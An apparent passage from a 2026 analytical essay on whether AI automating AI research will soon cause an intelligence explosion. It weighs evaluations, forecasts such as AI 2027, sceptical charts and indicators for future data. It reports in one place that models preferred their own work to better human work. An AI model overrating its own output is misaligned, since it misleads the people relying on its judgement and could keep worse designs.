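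For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The two leading models were roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

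They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This may be the most serious weakness for a self-improving agent, because it may keep the worse of two designs if it can't tell which is better. METR's latest tests suggest a similar weakness. METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

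These are failures of judgement, and they may not last because models are improving quickly. For now, they help explain why Anthropic still relies on people for the most important contributions even though AI writes most of its code.

### What forecasters expected

In interviews for an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. They know the systems best, but people who choose to work at these companies may be more likely than other researchers to believe in rapid progress. The technical workers in METR's survey had more modest expectations. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast that it would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

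The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team has since pushed its estimates to later dates, but the progress METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. In November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

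Others who take the risk seriously are less certain. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if AI weren't at least close to doing so by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

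Naam makes the most detailed sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. He finds that extrapolations of METR's chart give time horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, while those in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's actual horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

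Naam is right that the forecasts overstate what AI can reliably do without supervision. But AI can also speed up research under supervision, and most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against an explosion without human involvement than against people making faster progress by using AI. The quick rise in OpenAI's success rates on hard tasks is also compatible with slow growth at 80% reliability, if agents are becoming capable of harder work faster than they are becoming dependable.

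Other forecasts underestimated progress. METR's findings at Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz, who had expected substantial acceleration, notes that even METR's team had not. He argues that others should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies were already describing much the same pace of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studies automated AI research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its lowest alternative estimate is not.

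These underestimates are only weak evidence for an explosion. They concern a single year of progress, and they count as underestimates only if METR's study is right, which outsiders can't fully check. Someone who correctly predicted steep exponential growth could still be wrong about whether the growth rate will rise.

### What the next data could show

The most direct test is whether doubling times keep getting shorter. Suppose a time horizon starts at 27 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months. The table shows how it grows if each later doubling takes as long as the one before, 10% longer, or 10% less time.

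| Each doubling takes | Horizon after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 83 hours | 219 hours | 1,100 hours |
| the same time | 86 hours | 272 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 90 hours | 389 hours | 37,000 hours |

After six months, the three paths differ by less than a tenth, which is far less than the uncertainty in measuring a single model. The difference would still be hard to detect after a year. It would be obvious after two years, but by then an explosion might be well under way.

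Overall doubling times can shorten even if no single company's progress is speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, even though neither company had to grow faster than before. If one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. An index of the best models could accelerate in the same way when a faster-growing company takes the lead, so it is better to track each company separately.

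A slowdown in spending would be more informative. If investors stopped paying for ever more chips and models kept improving at least as fast, AI's own work on improving models would probably be replacing the gains from added chips. If progress slowed too, most of the earlier gains must have depended on the spending, as Benthall would expect.

It would also help to compare how much of a company's work AI does with how fast the company's models improve. If Google delegated half of its code changes to AI and its index still rose no faster, automation would be replacing people without speeding up research. If Anthropic's productivity gains kept growing while its models improved at a constant rate, ideas would be getting harder to find about as fast as AI got better at finding them. Proponents of an explosion should expect the rate of improvement to keep rising without extra growth in computing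 power, and the productivity gains to spread to work that computers can't check, including choosing what to research next.
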